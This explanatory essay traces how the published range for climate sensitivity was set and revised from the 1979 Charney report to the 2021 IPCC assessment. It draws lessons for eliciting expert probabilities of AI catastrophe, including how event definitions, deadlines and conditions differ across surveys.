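# What the long stability of climate sensitivity ranges teaches about eliciting AI risk estimates

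## What is being estimated in each case?

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A 1979 report for the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The published range stayed at or near those numbers until 2021, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research for governments, narrowed it. An AI catastrophe probability is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a defined size by a defined date. Researchers have been collecting these estimates for more than a decade, and they differ widely. The two are worth comparing because climate scientists have much longer experience of publishing, defending and revising an uncertain number.

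### Climate sensitivity

The current estimate of climate sensitivity comes from *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment. The chapter defines sensitivity using an idealised experiment in which carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level, from about 280 to 560 parts per million, and stays there. The climate then settles until incoming and outgoing energy balance when averaged over several centuries. The definition leaves out the slow response of the ice sheets, which may take millennia. It also leaves out any extra carbon dioxide that a warmer land and ocean might release, because the experiment fixes the concentration.

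Carbon dioxide warms the Earth by reducing the heat that escapes to space. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and, in a stable climate, sends the same amount back to space as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared much better than it absorbs sunlight. When there is more of it, the radiation that escapes to space leaves from higher up, where, as *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (2024) explains, the air is thinner and colder. Colder air radiates less, so energy arrives faster than it leaves, and the planet warms until the two match again.

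Climate scientists call the initial shortfall a forcing. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, Forster and colleagues put it at 3.93 watts per square metre, plus or minus 0.47. *How Can We Avert Dangerous Climate Change?* (2007) compares the effect to a sun about 2% brighter. This estimate is fairly secure because, according to *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011), a figure of about 4 watts can be calculated without a climate model, by summing the change in heat radiation over the planet.

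A planet radiates about 3.22 watts per square metre more for each degree it warms. If nothing else changed, the temperature would have to rise by 3.93 ÷ 3.22, or about 1.2 °C, to close the gap.

Warming also causes other changes, and those that add to the warming or reduce it are called feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Snow and sea ice melt and expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds change in height, amount and make-up. The table gives the size of each response as assessed by Forster and colleagues. A minus sign means that the response sends more energy to space, which limits the warming.

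| Response to warming | Watts per m² for each °C | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and air radiate more heat | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 |
| More water vapour, with a changed temperature profile | +1.30 | +1.1 to +1.5 |
| Less snow and sea ice | +0.35 | +0.10 to +0.60 |
| Changed clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to +0.94 |
| Total, including small further terms | −1.16 | −1.81 to −0.51 |

With the feedbacks included, each degree of warming closes only 1.16 watts of the gap instead of 3.22, so the planet has to warm by 3.93 ÷ 1.16, or about 3.4 °C, to close it. Forster and colleagues give a lower best estimate of 3 °C because they also weigh evidence from past climates and recent warming.

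It is often easier to use the feedback factor, *f*, the share of the final warming that comes from the climate's own amplifying responses. The final warming is then 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − *f*), where 1.2 °C is the warming from carbon dioxide alone. A sensitivity of 3 °C implies an *f* of about 0.6, so feedbacks cause more than half of the expected warming.

Most of the uncertainty comes from clouds. Low clouds mainly reflect sunlight and cool the surface, while high clouds mainly trap heat. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a companion to the same IPCC assessment by Allan, Arias and colleagues, points out that clouds form through processes on scales far smaller than a global model can represent. Moving the cloud term from the bottom to the top of its range in the table, with every other term fixed, raises the calculated sensitivity from about 2.3 to about 6.1 °C.

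### Why nobody can measure it directly

Carbon dioxide has not yet doubled from its pre-industrial level. It stood at about 408 parts per million when *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) reviewed the evidence. Even after a doubling, an observer would have to wait centuries for the oceans to finish warming.

Estimating climate sensitivity from the warming since 1850, about 1.1 °C, requires separating the effect of carbon dioxide from other influences. Air pollution added aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and these offset an uncertain amount of the greenhouse warming.

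Forster and colleagues put the total human forcing up to 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre. The planet had yet to respond to about 0.79 watts of that. As a rough calculation, scaling 1.1 °C from the remaining 1.93 watts up to 3.93 gives a sensitivity of about 2.2 °C. But their range for the total forcing runs from 1.96 to 3.48 watts, which gives sensitivities from 1.6 to 3.7 °C. The start dates of the figures do not match exactly, so the decimals mean little. Because the feedbacks may also strengthen as the pattern of warming changes, Forster and colleagues treat the modern record as good evidence against a low sensitivity but do not let it set the upper limit by itself.

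Researchers can also estimate climate sensitivity from the distant past, because ancient climates had time to settle. *How Can We Avert Dangerous Climate Change?* derives a value of about 3 °C from climate swings over the past 700,000 years, without relying on simulated clouds. This result also depends on choosing which changes, such as the growth of ice sheets, to count as causes and which to count as responses. Each estimate is an inference, and somebody has to judge how reliable it is.

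### Stating an uncertain number

Scientists in this position give a spread of values. A probability distribution assigns a share of the total probability, 100%, to each part of the range of possible values. Its median is the value with half of the probability on either side. The IPCC reports parts of such distributions in words, and IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) attaches a fixed meaning to each:

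| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | more than 99% |
| Extremely likely | more than 95% |
| Very likely | more than 90% |
| Likely | more than 66% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | less than 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | less than 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% |

Forster and colleagues judge that climate sensitivity is likely between 2.5 and 4 °C, very likely between 2 and 5 °C, and virtually certain to exceed 1.5 °C. "Likely" is weaker here than it may sound, since it leaves up to about one chance in three that the true value lies outside the range.

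The IPCC distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which describes how well scientists understand the subject. For example, one can have high confidence that two dice will probably not both come up six. The IPCC also separates value uncertainty from structural uncertainty. Value uncertainty comes from incomplete or inaccurate data, and statistical methods can usually estimate its size. Structural uncertainty arises when a model may leave out important processes, and IPCC authors generally rely on their collective judgement to assess it.

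When structural doubt is severe enough, analysts call it deep uncertainty, meaning that experts do not know or do not agree on the right model or probabilities. Someone can still give a precise percentage, but it expresses that person's belief, and the decimal places don't show how well anyone understands the process.

### AI catastrophe probabilities

A probability of AI catastrophe means little unless the question specifies the event, the date and any condition. Two real questions differ in all three.

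In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The question had no condition and no deadline, so one respondent could have been thinking of 2040 and another of the year 3000.

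In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a much narrower question to a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines the event as a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (roughly 800 million people today) within five years. Panel members gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, each under two conditions. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Changing only the condition, from slow to rapid progress, raised the median expert's figure for 2100 from 2% to 10%.

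These are different events, and either could happen without the other. An engineered plague that killed a billion people, after which civilisation recovered, would count for the institute but not for Grace and colleagues. Grace and colleagues would count a permanent seizure of power by machines even if it killed hardly anyone, but the institute would not. Two people who both answer "5%", one to each question, do not necessarily agree on the probability of either event.

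The conditions attached to an estimate are easily lost when people repeat it. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents a question that assumed "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose a respondent puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% on that assumption, but sees only a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist. Leaving aside other routes to catastrophe, that person's overall probability is 5%, and a headline could report either figure.

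The size of the disaster varies even more. For its 2022 forecasting tournament, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study with 272 experts, uses a much lower threshold. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the study defines a "catastrophic outcome" as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so a cyberattack could qualify through financial loss alone. The experts estimated the chance of such an outcome over five years.

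Thresholds like these are used partly because forecasters need an event whose occurrence people could later agree on. The institute's question-writers once tried to define "existential catastrophe" in a way that stayed close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One of them, Jhrosenberg, recalls in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that they could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether that had happened. A death toll is easier to agree on, but it leaves out some of the outcomes that worry people most.

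### Judgement by a set procedure

Expert elicitation uses a set procedure to ask experts for numerical judgements and their uncertainty. The procedure matters because people's first answers depend on the wording of the question and on what others have already said. The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. MIT Sloan reports that the study ran three rounds in late 2025 and kept every contribution anonymous. By contrast, forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. An IPCC chapter team uses a looser process than either, weighing the literature and agreeing on a range.

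Summaries of an elicitation usually give the median across experts, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Readers can therefore learn little from a median of 5% about how much the experts disagree. Half of them could have answered 4% and the other half 6%, or the answers could have run from almost zero to 90%.

Climate sensitivity is a physical quantity and an AI catastrophe is an event, which limits the comparison, but the people who estimate them face some of the same difficulties. Both must use judgement to get from evidence to a number. Forster and colleagues have a shared equation and measured forcings to constrain theirs, whereas Grace and colleagues concede that there are no established methods for making judgements like their respondents' well. Neither group can expect to check its estimates against outcomes soon, because the climate will take centuries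 to settle and Hadshar expects many decades to pass before anyone knows which of the tournament's forecasts were more accurate.

Policymakers cannot wait that long. Hausfather cites an economic study that valued halving the uncertainty in climate sensitivity at trillions of dollars, because governments could then better decide how fast to cut emissions. Grace and colleagues offer their survey as one piece of evidence for decision-makers in companies and governments.

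How climate scientists handled their range may therefore inform three decisions about AI risk, though any lesson carried from one field to the other is an inference. The first is how to ask the question, including which event, date and condition to specify, and whether experts see other people's numbers before giving their own. The second is how to combine answers that may differ by a factor of 100. The third is what evidence would be enough to change a published estimate.

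## Where did the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C come from, and how did it change?

The range came from a five-day meeting at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, had asked the US National Academy of Sciences to summarise what scientists knew about carbon dioxide and climate. The Academy gave the task to nine scientists, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The others were Akio Arakawa, James Baker, Bert Bolin, Robert Dickinson, Richard Goody, Cecil Leith, Henry Stommel and Carl Wunsch. The Academy's Climate Research Board had looked outside its own membership, hoping to find unbiased views.

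The panel did not think it was qualified to forecast how much fuel the world would burn, so it asked only how the climate would respond to a known rise in carbon dioxide. It focused on how much a doubling would eventually warm the planet. James Hansen, a NASA modeller whom the panel consulted, thinks a forecast for the coming decades would soon have proved wrong (*Charney's Puzzle*, 2024). The panel expected the oceans to delay the warming by decades, but the delay turned out to be centuries.

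### What the panel had to go on

The panel ran no models of its own. It relied mainly on general circulation models, which simulate the atmosphere in three dimensions, from two groups. Syukuro Manabe led one at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, and Hansen led the other at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. The panel's report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), compared five sets of results. The panel left out a British model because it fixed the sea surface temperature in advance, and surface temperature was what the panel wanted to estimate.

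| Run | Seasons | Clouds respond to warming | Warming from doubled CO₂ | How the panel got the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | No | No | About 3 °C (one hemisphere) | Published paper |
| Manabe 2 | No | Yes | About 3 °C (one hemisphere) | Unpublished manuscript |
| Manabe 3 | Yes | No | About 2 °C | Personal communication |
| Hansen 1 | Yes | Yes | 3.5 °C | Research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | No | Yes | 3.9 °C | Personal communication |

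Manabe's group had run the model in the third row with four times the carbon dioxide, and the panel halved the resulting warming to get 2 °C.

The panel then tried to work out why the models disagreed. In Hansen's model, storm clouds probably carried moisture too high, and snow and ice reached too far towards the equator. Both errors would exaggerate the warming. Manabe's models probably carried too little moisture upwards, and two of the three runs had too little snow and ice, so they would tend to understate the warming. The panel therefore treated Manabe's 2 °C as an approximate lower bound. They took the upper bound of 3.5 °C from the first of Hansen's two runs, which they considered the more realistic.

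Next they added margins for error. They subtracted 0.5 °C from the lower bound because they had found no evidence that low or middle clouds would offset much of the warming. They added 1 °C to the upper bound because they were less sure about high clouds. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C. They called the bounds from the models "at best informed guesses".

A simpler calculation gave almost the same range. The panel estimated that the Earth loses an extra 1.7 ± 0.8 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Dividing a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre by that figure gives warming of roughly 1.6 to 4.5 °C, with 2.4 °C as a likely value. The agreement is some reassurance that the range did not depend entirely on two groups' models, although the simpler calculation could not settle the effect of clouds either.

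### Manabe's recollection

A different, better-known story about the range comes from Manabe's recollection of the meeting, which the reporter Richard Kerr published in the journal *Science* in 2004. Manabe remembered telling the panel on the first day that his model warmed by 2 °C, and Hansen reporting 4 °C the next day. According to Manabe, Charney then chose half a degree as a reasonable margin of error, subtracted it from Manabe's number and added it to Hansen's. Kerr also reported that more than one researcher at a recent workshop had dismissed the range, and the 3 °C in the middle of it, as hand waving. RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, repeated the half-degree story and judged that the early range stood on "rather shaky grounds".

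The two accounts give the same numbers because 4 + 0.5 and 3.5 + 1 both equal 4.5. Manabe's version leaves out his own two runs at 3 °C and the reasons for a larger margin at the top. Hansen also remembers results of 2 °C and about 4 °C, which he discussed with the panel by telephone, but he does not attribute a half-degree rule to Charney.

Both accounts could be true. Charney might have proposed the range by a rule of thumb, and the members might have worked out the justification afterwards, as they went on consulting one another for weeks. Or Manabe, speaking 25 years later, might have simplified a longer argument. Either way, the panel used judgement to derive a range from a handful of mostly unpublished results. Critics can at least object to a particular step in the written reasoning, such as the extra degree for high clouds.

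### A wider range in 1985

Scientists did put forward a wider range a few years later. The international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) prepared an assessment for a conference at Villach, Austria, in October 1985. Bert Bolin, who had sat on Charney's panel, directed the work. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the assessment, which gave a range of 1.5 to 5.5 °C, with the conference's statement, which gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

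Scientists had an earlier hint that the top of the range might be too low. At an interim meeting in 1983, they reported that models gave 1.5 to 4 °C but warned that the true uncertainty could be larger, since the models omitted several potentially important feedbacks.

It is not clear why the conference went back to 4.5 °C. Franz gives no reason, and there is no sign that anyone argued against the wider range. James Bruce, who chaired the conference, recalled that the 89 participants spent one day on the science, dissented very little and considered the SCOPE assessment the best available. But they were also more cautious than the assessment on other points. They lowered the top of its range for sea-level rise from 165 to 140 centimetres and declined to attribute the warming already observed to greenhouse gases. So they may have been weakening strong claims in general, rather than favouring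 the 1979 figure.

In 1990, Mitchell, Manabe and colleagues called 1.5 to 4.5 °C the "previously accepted range" in *Equilibrium Climate Change*, a chapter of the IPCC's first assessment. They cited the Charney report and the SCOPE volume in support, even though SCOPE's own assessment had gone up to 5.5 °C. They may have been thinking of the conference statement, which Franz quotes from the same volume.

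### Seven assessments

The table compares the Charney report with the six IPCC assessments that followed.

| Year | Range | Best estimate | Probability attached to the range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | Near 3 °C | "Probable error", conventionally 50% | Two groups' models and simpler calculations |
| 1990 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C | Not defined | Over 20 model runs, a feedback calculation and observed warming |
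| 1995 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C | Not defined | Mostly models |
| 2001 | 1.5–4.5 °C | None | "Likely", in the everyday sense | Mostly models |
| 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | About 3 °C | More than 66% | Models, observed warming and past climates |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | None | At least 66% | Similar kinds of evidence, which disagreed |
| 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 3 °C | At least 66% | Several lines of evidence combined |

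The range published in 1990 differed from the model results behind it. By then nine groups had run more than 20 simulations, with results from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, many of them clustered around 4 °C. Mitchell and colleagues distrusted the cluster because most of those models ignored changes in the make-up of clouds, for example from ice to water droplets, and the models that included some of these changes warmed by less than 4 °C. But in other experiments such changes increased the warming in some models and reduced it in others, so they did not feel able to lower the top of the range. They concluded that the models gave no "compelling reason" to alter the range.

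They were even less comfortable with a best estimate. Most scientists declined to give a single number, but the IPCC needed one to illustrate its scenarios of future warming. Mitchell and colleagues chose 2.5 °C, well below the cluster of model results. They had repeated a feedback calculation by Robert Dickinson, another member of Charney's panel, and obtained 1.7 to 4.1 °C, with 2.4 °C for the middle value of the feedbacks. The warming observed so far also fitted a low sensitivity better, if only greenhouse gases had affected it. They did not trust that assumption, so they did not use the observations to narrow the range.

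The models kept changing while the range stayed the same. The IPCC's *Quantifying the Range of Climate Change Projections* (2007) lists the average sensitivity of the models available for three successive assessments. The last column below shows the range within one standard deviation of the average, which would include about two-thirds of the models if their results followed a bell curve.

| Assessment | Models | Average ± one standard deviation | Resulting span |
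|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 17 | 3.8 ± 0.78 °C | 3.0–4.6 °C |
| 2001 | 15 | 3.5 ± 0.92 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |
| 2007 | 18 | 3.26 ± 0.69 °C | 2.6–4.0 °C |

The models' average sensitivity fell by about half a degree between 1995 and 2007, but the top of the published range did not change. The bottom of the range did not match the spread of the models either. In 1995 it was 1.5 °C, almost three standard deviations below their average. The assessments relied heavily on models, but the experts evidently did not take the range directly from the model results.

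They had good reason not to. Modelling groups submit whatever models they have, and nobody chooses the collection to represent every plausible way the climate might work. If most of the models share a mistake about clouds, their estimates can agree closely and still be wrong.

### The same numbers with different meanings

In 1979 Charney and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity at 3 °C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". By convention, a range given by a probable error has a 50% chance of containing the true value. According to Hansen, Charney later explained that he meant at least a 50% chance. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range a probability of at least 66%.

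Suppose the Charney panel's uncertainty had followed a bell curve centred on 3 °C, with half of the probability between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. To cover 66%, the range would have had to run from about 0.9 to 5.1 °C. The IPCC's 2013 range was about 30% narrower than that, a difference readers would miss if they compared only the published end points, which were the same as Charney's. The panel specified no such curve, and it had firmly rejected the idea of negligible warming, so this is only an illustration.

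The labels were vaguer in between. IPCC (2007) acknowledges that the 1990 assessment did not define how likely the true value was to lie within the range. In 2001 the technical summary called the range "likely". The IPCC had by then circulated guidance to its authors on describing uncertainty, but they used the word in its ordinary sense, and the chapter that assessed the range cited no study that gave probabilities for climate sensitivity. Most other ranges in the 2001 summary for policymakers were 95% intervals, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that the sensitivity range was one too.

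Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, thinks the comparison with 1979 is misleading for another reason. In remarks republished by Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, he argues that Charney's panel knew too little about the climate to justify so narrow a range, and that its estimate of the uncertainty was "way, way too small". If he is right, much of what scientists learned later went into justifying a range that the panel had published too early. Dessler is judging with hindsight, but the panel itself described its bounds as guesses, which lends his view some support.

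### Why the lower bound rose in 2007

In July 2004, the IPCC held a workshop in Paris to prepare for its next assessment and look for a better way to estimate climate sensitivity. In its announcement, the IPCC noted that the estimate had been uncertain by a factor of three throughout the previous three assessments. Recent studies had suggested that scientists could learn which sensitivities were plausible by comparing models with observations of the present and past climate.

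The 2007 assessment drew on several such comparisons. Most studies of the warming since the nineteenth century found that a sensitivity below 1.5 °C was very unlikely. Other researchers took a single climate model, varied its uncertain settings and checked each version against the present climate. They found a most likely value of about 3.2 °C, with values below about 2 °C very unlikely. Models with a sensitivity near 3 °C also best reproduced the cooling after large volcanic eruptions, and evidence from the last ice age was broadly consistent with the rest.

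On this basis the IPCC raised the lower bound to 2 °C and gave a best estimate of about 3 °C. It also judged that the sensitivity very likely (with at least 90% probability) exceeded the old lower bound of 1.5 °C.

The upper bound stayed at 4.5 °C because the same observations could not rule out higher values, given the uncertainty about aerosols and how much heat the oceans had absorbed. *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes* (Knutti and Hegerl, 2008) gives the same range of about 2 to 4.5 °C and also finds high values fundamentally difficult to rule out.

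Combining the evidence still required judgement, because the IPCC knew of no established formal method for merging the separate results into one probability distribution. Most of the individual studies were overconfident because they ignored the possibility that their models left out something important. But several largely independent methods gave similar values, which justified more confidence than any one study could. After weighing these considerations, the IPCC decided that the agreement was strong enough to raise the lower bound by half a degree.

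### Why it fell back in 2013

Six years later the IPCC lowered the bottom of the range back to 1.5 °C and no longer gave a best estimate. It explained in a footnote that there was "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies".

The disagreement came mainly from recent observations, because estimates from the historical record of warming were lower than those from other evidence. Scientists at the time could not explain the mismatch quantitatively (RealClimate, 2020), so they could not tell whether the higher estimates were wrong or the historical record was a poor guide to eventual warming. With that question open, the IPCC widened the range to include the lower values.

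The lower bound of 1.5 °C therefore had a different origin in 2013 than in 1979. Charney's panel had subtracted a margin from the lowest model result, while the IPCC in 2013 was allowing for a conflict between bodies of evidence that hardly existed in 1979. Some of what scientists had learned since then had made them less certain.

Critics of climate science suspected other motives. *Just one number* (Pearce, 2013) collected reactions on the day the IPCC published its summary. The Dutch writer Marcel Crok accused the IPCC of hiding good news from policymakers by giving no best estimate, which he assumed would have been lower than 3 °C. The blogger Andrew Montford called the omission "disreputable" because he thought it concealed how much faster the climate was warming in the models than in reality.

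Pearce was more sympathetic and wondered whether the IPCC should ever have published a best estimate. A single number lets politicians treat a difficult choice as though experts had already made it. But one of his readers pointed out that a range alone does not show how the probability is distributed within it. A government would plan differently if most of the probability lay near 2 °C than if it lay near 4 °C, and after 2013 the IPCC's summary range did not show which was the case.

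According to RealClimate, scientists later resolved much of the mismatch by accounting for where the sea surface had warmed and for a small difference in how aerosols and greenhouse gases affect the climate. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2023) says that scientists' views changed little for many years before the IPCC concluded in 2021 that it knew the sensitivity much better than before. The new likely range was half as wide as Charney's, and the IPCC gave a best estimate again.

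## Why did the range hold for four decades?

Between 1979 and 2013, extensive research on clouds, oceans and ice ages raised the lower end of the published range by half a degree, and then conflicting evidence brought it back down. There are three main explanations for the range's stability. Feedbacks may magnify small uncertainties so much that better research barely narrows the range. The scientists and government officials who used the range may have had reasons to keep it unchanged. Or the range may have been about right from the start, so that new evidence remained consistent with it. More than one of these could be true, but they have different implications for which end of the range should have moved, and when.

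### The arithmetic of feedbacks

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, made the mathematical case. They started from the formula in which the final warming is 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − *f*), where *f* is the feedback factor. Studies of climate models typically gave an *f* of about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Putting the middle value and one standard deviation on either side into the formula gives:

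| *f* | 1 − *f* | Final warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 2.5 °C |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 3.4 °C |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 5.5 °C |

The steps in *f* are equal, but the step down removes 0.9 °C of warming and the step up adds 2 °C. As *f* approaches 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the warming grows without limit.

Roe and Baker assumed that errors in *f* follow a bell curve and worked out the probability density for a warming of *T* degrees:

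*h*(*T*) = [1 ÷ (*s*√(2π))] × [1.2 ÷ *T*²] × exp{−½ [(1 − *m* − 1.2/*T*) ÷ *s*]²}

Here *m* is the average value of *f* and *s* is its standard deviation. The factor 1.2 ÷ *T*² produces the lopsided shape, and the rest is the ordinary bell curve for *f*. Warming rises from 3 to 4 °C when *f* increases from 0.60 to 0.70, but an increase of only 0.03 takes it from 6 to 7 °C, so a modest error in *f* corresponds to a wide range of very high temperatures.

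Most of the 0.13 came from clouds. In one of the two model comparisons that Roe and Baker used, the standard deviation was 0.12 for clouds, 0.04 for water vapour and the temperature profile together, and 0.02 for snow and ice. If the errors are independent, their variances add, which gives a total standard deviation of about 0.13. Eliminating the last two errors would have reduced that total only to 0.12. Scientists could therefore have learned a lot about the climate without narrowing the range much, as long as clouds remained poorly understood.

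Halving the total uncertainty, to 0.065, would have narrowed the warming one standard deviation either side of the middle from 2.5–5.5 °C to 2.9–4.2 °C. That is a big improvement, mostly at the upper end. Yet Roe and Baker concluded that reducing the uncertainty in individual processes would do little to reduce the uncertainty in climate sensitivity. They thought this was probably why the range had not narrowed in three decades, and did not expect the next IPCC range to be very different.

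They based this conclusion mainly on the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C, just above the IPCC's range. The table shows the results of their formula at four levels of uncertainty, with the average *f* fixed at 0.65.

| Standard deviation of *f* | Warming within one standard deviation | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance of more than 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2–8.0 °C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 2.5–5.5 °C | 20% | 6% |
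| 0.10 | 2.7–4.8 °C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.065 | 2.9–4.2 °C | 10% | 0.1% |

The last column includes values of *f* of 1 or more, which would mean runaway warming. Reducing the uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.10 shrinks the whole range by almost two-thirds but does not change the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C.

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, accepted that feedbacks amplify uncertainty but called the insensitivity Roe and Baker reported a mathematical artefact. With no uncertainty, the chance of landing in a fixed interval above the middle of any distribution is zero. As the distribution widens, that chance rises, levels off, and then falls as more of the distribution spreads beyond the interval. Roe and Baker had been looking at the range where it levels off. Hannart and colleagues found that, by any standard measure of spread, the uncertainty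 in sensitivity shrinks roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in *f*. When *f* is around 0.65, cutting 0.01 from its spread cuts about 0.1 °C from the spread in sensitivity. They also estimated the spread of *f* in then-current models at about 0.09, low enough that reducing it further would lower even the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C.

*How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) defended the original argument but conceded that the range narrows, by any measure, when the uncertainty in *f* falls. It argued that the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C is hard to reduce. In the table, halving the uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers that chance from 34% to 20%. The paper also measured the range's lopsidedness by dividing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. Roughly halving the uncertainty in *f*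 cut this ratio from four to two.

A separate objection is that real feedbacks may change as the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, argued that the unpredictability appears only because Roe and Baker treated a non-linear system as linear. In response, Roe and Armour estimated the size of the non-linearity from published studies and found that it would have to be about 20 times larger to make the distribution symmetrical.

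Hannart and colleagues had the stronger argument on whether research can shrink the range, but Roe and Baker identified a real reason why the top of the range was harder to pin down than the bottom. The same problem affects estimates from observed warming. Roe and Armour used a warming of 0.76 °C and a net forcing, after subtracting the heat still going into the ocean, of 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre. Scaling up to a doubling of carbon dioxide gives a sensitivity of about 3.1 °C. If the net forcing was one standard deviation higher, the estimate falls to 1.9 °C, but if it was one standard deviation lower, the estimate rises to 8 °C. The IPCC also noted in 2007 that most observable quantities change less and less as sensitivity rises, so observations can hardly separate a high value from a very high one.

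The arithmetic does not explain the published ranges, though. Taken at face value, an *f* of 0.65 ± 0.13 implies a likely range of roughly 2.5 to 5.5 °C, which the IPCC never published. It also implies a less than one in a thousand chance that sensitivity is below 1.5 °C, so the bottom of the range should have been easier to move than the top.

The symmetry of the 1979 estimate is also odd. The Charney panel's 3 °C corresponds to an *f* of 0.6, and its lower bound of 1.5 °C to an *f* of 0.2. An equal error in the other direction would raise *f* to 1 and make the warming infinite. The panel could reasonably have thought *f* was more likely to be too high than too low, but nothing in the feedback formula leads to equal margins in degrees.

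### Why people might have kept the numbers

Jeroen van der Sluijs, Josée van Eijndhoven, Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne offered a different kind of explanation in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998). Climate science had changed dramatically in the previous two decades, but the range in the international assessments had not. They argued that the fixed numbers held together groups with different interests, and could do so because scientists kept adapting what the numbers meant. They called such an estimate an anchoring device.

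The meaning of climate sensitivity changed. As Lahn (2022) recounts in *Boundary Objects*, modellers first used it to compare models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each one and looking at how much it warmed. When they had to explain their results to governments, it became shorthand for how much warming to expect. At the first conference of the countries in the UN climate convention, held in Berlin in 1995, IPCC chair Bert Bolin presented the range to government representatives as one of the scientists' main messages. By then people were treating sensitivity as a measurable property of the real climate. That created a demand for better estimates, which shaped what scientists worked on.

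Van der Sluijs and his co-authors identified several ways in which scientists kept the numbers while accommodating new ideas. The assessments up to 1995 contain at least four examples:

- Authors changed the evidence behind the range, from two groups' models to those of nine.
- They moved the best estimate within it, from about 3 to 2.5 °C.
- They discounted results outside it, such as the highest model runs in 1990.
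- They stopped saying how likely the range was to contain the true value.

Each of these steps is scientifically defensible, and several were sensible, but they made the range very hard to contradict. Almost any new result is compatible with a range that has no stated probability, because a value outside it can be dismissed as one the range was never meant to cover.

The burden of proof also helped keep the range in place. A panel that looks for a compelling reason to alter the old range, as Mitchell and colleagues did in 1990, may reach a different answer from a panel that works out a range from scratch. The models' average sensitivity later fell by about half a degree, but in two steps, neither large enough to make a strong case for changing a range whose ends the IPCC always gave in half-degree increments.

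The range gave policymakers a result from complicated models that they could use without understanding the models. Lahn says it helped focus the debate about dangerous climate change on a limit for global temperature. The European Union adopted a limit of 2 °C in 1996, and the countries in the UN convention followed in 2010. Scientists could meanwhile go on treating sensitivity as an open research question, and the two groups didn't have to agree on exactly what the range meant.

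Something similar happened to another number from the IPCC's first report, the global warming potential, which converts other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Its value depends heavily on the number of years counted, because some gases leave the air much sooner than others. The report gave values for three periods as suggestions for discussion, but policymakers soon adopted the measure as though it were a fact about the climate, and used it to calculate permitted emissions and trade carbon credits.

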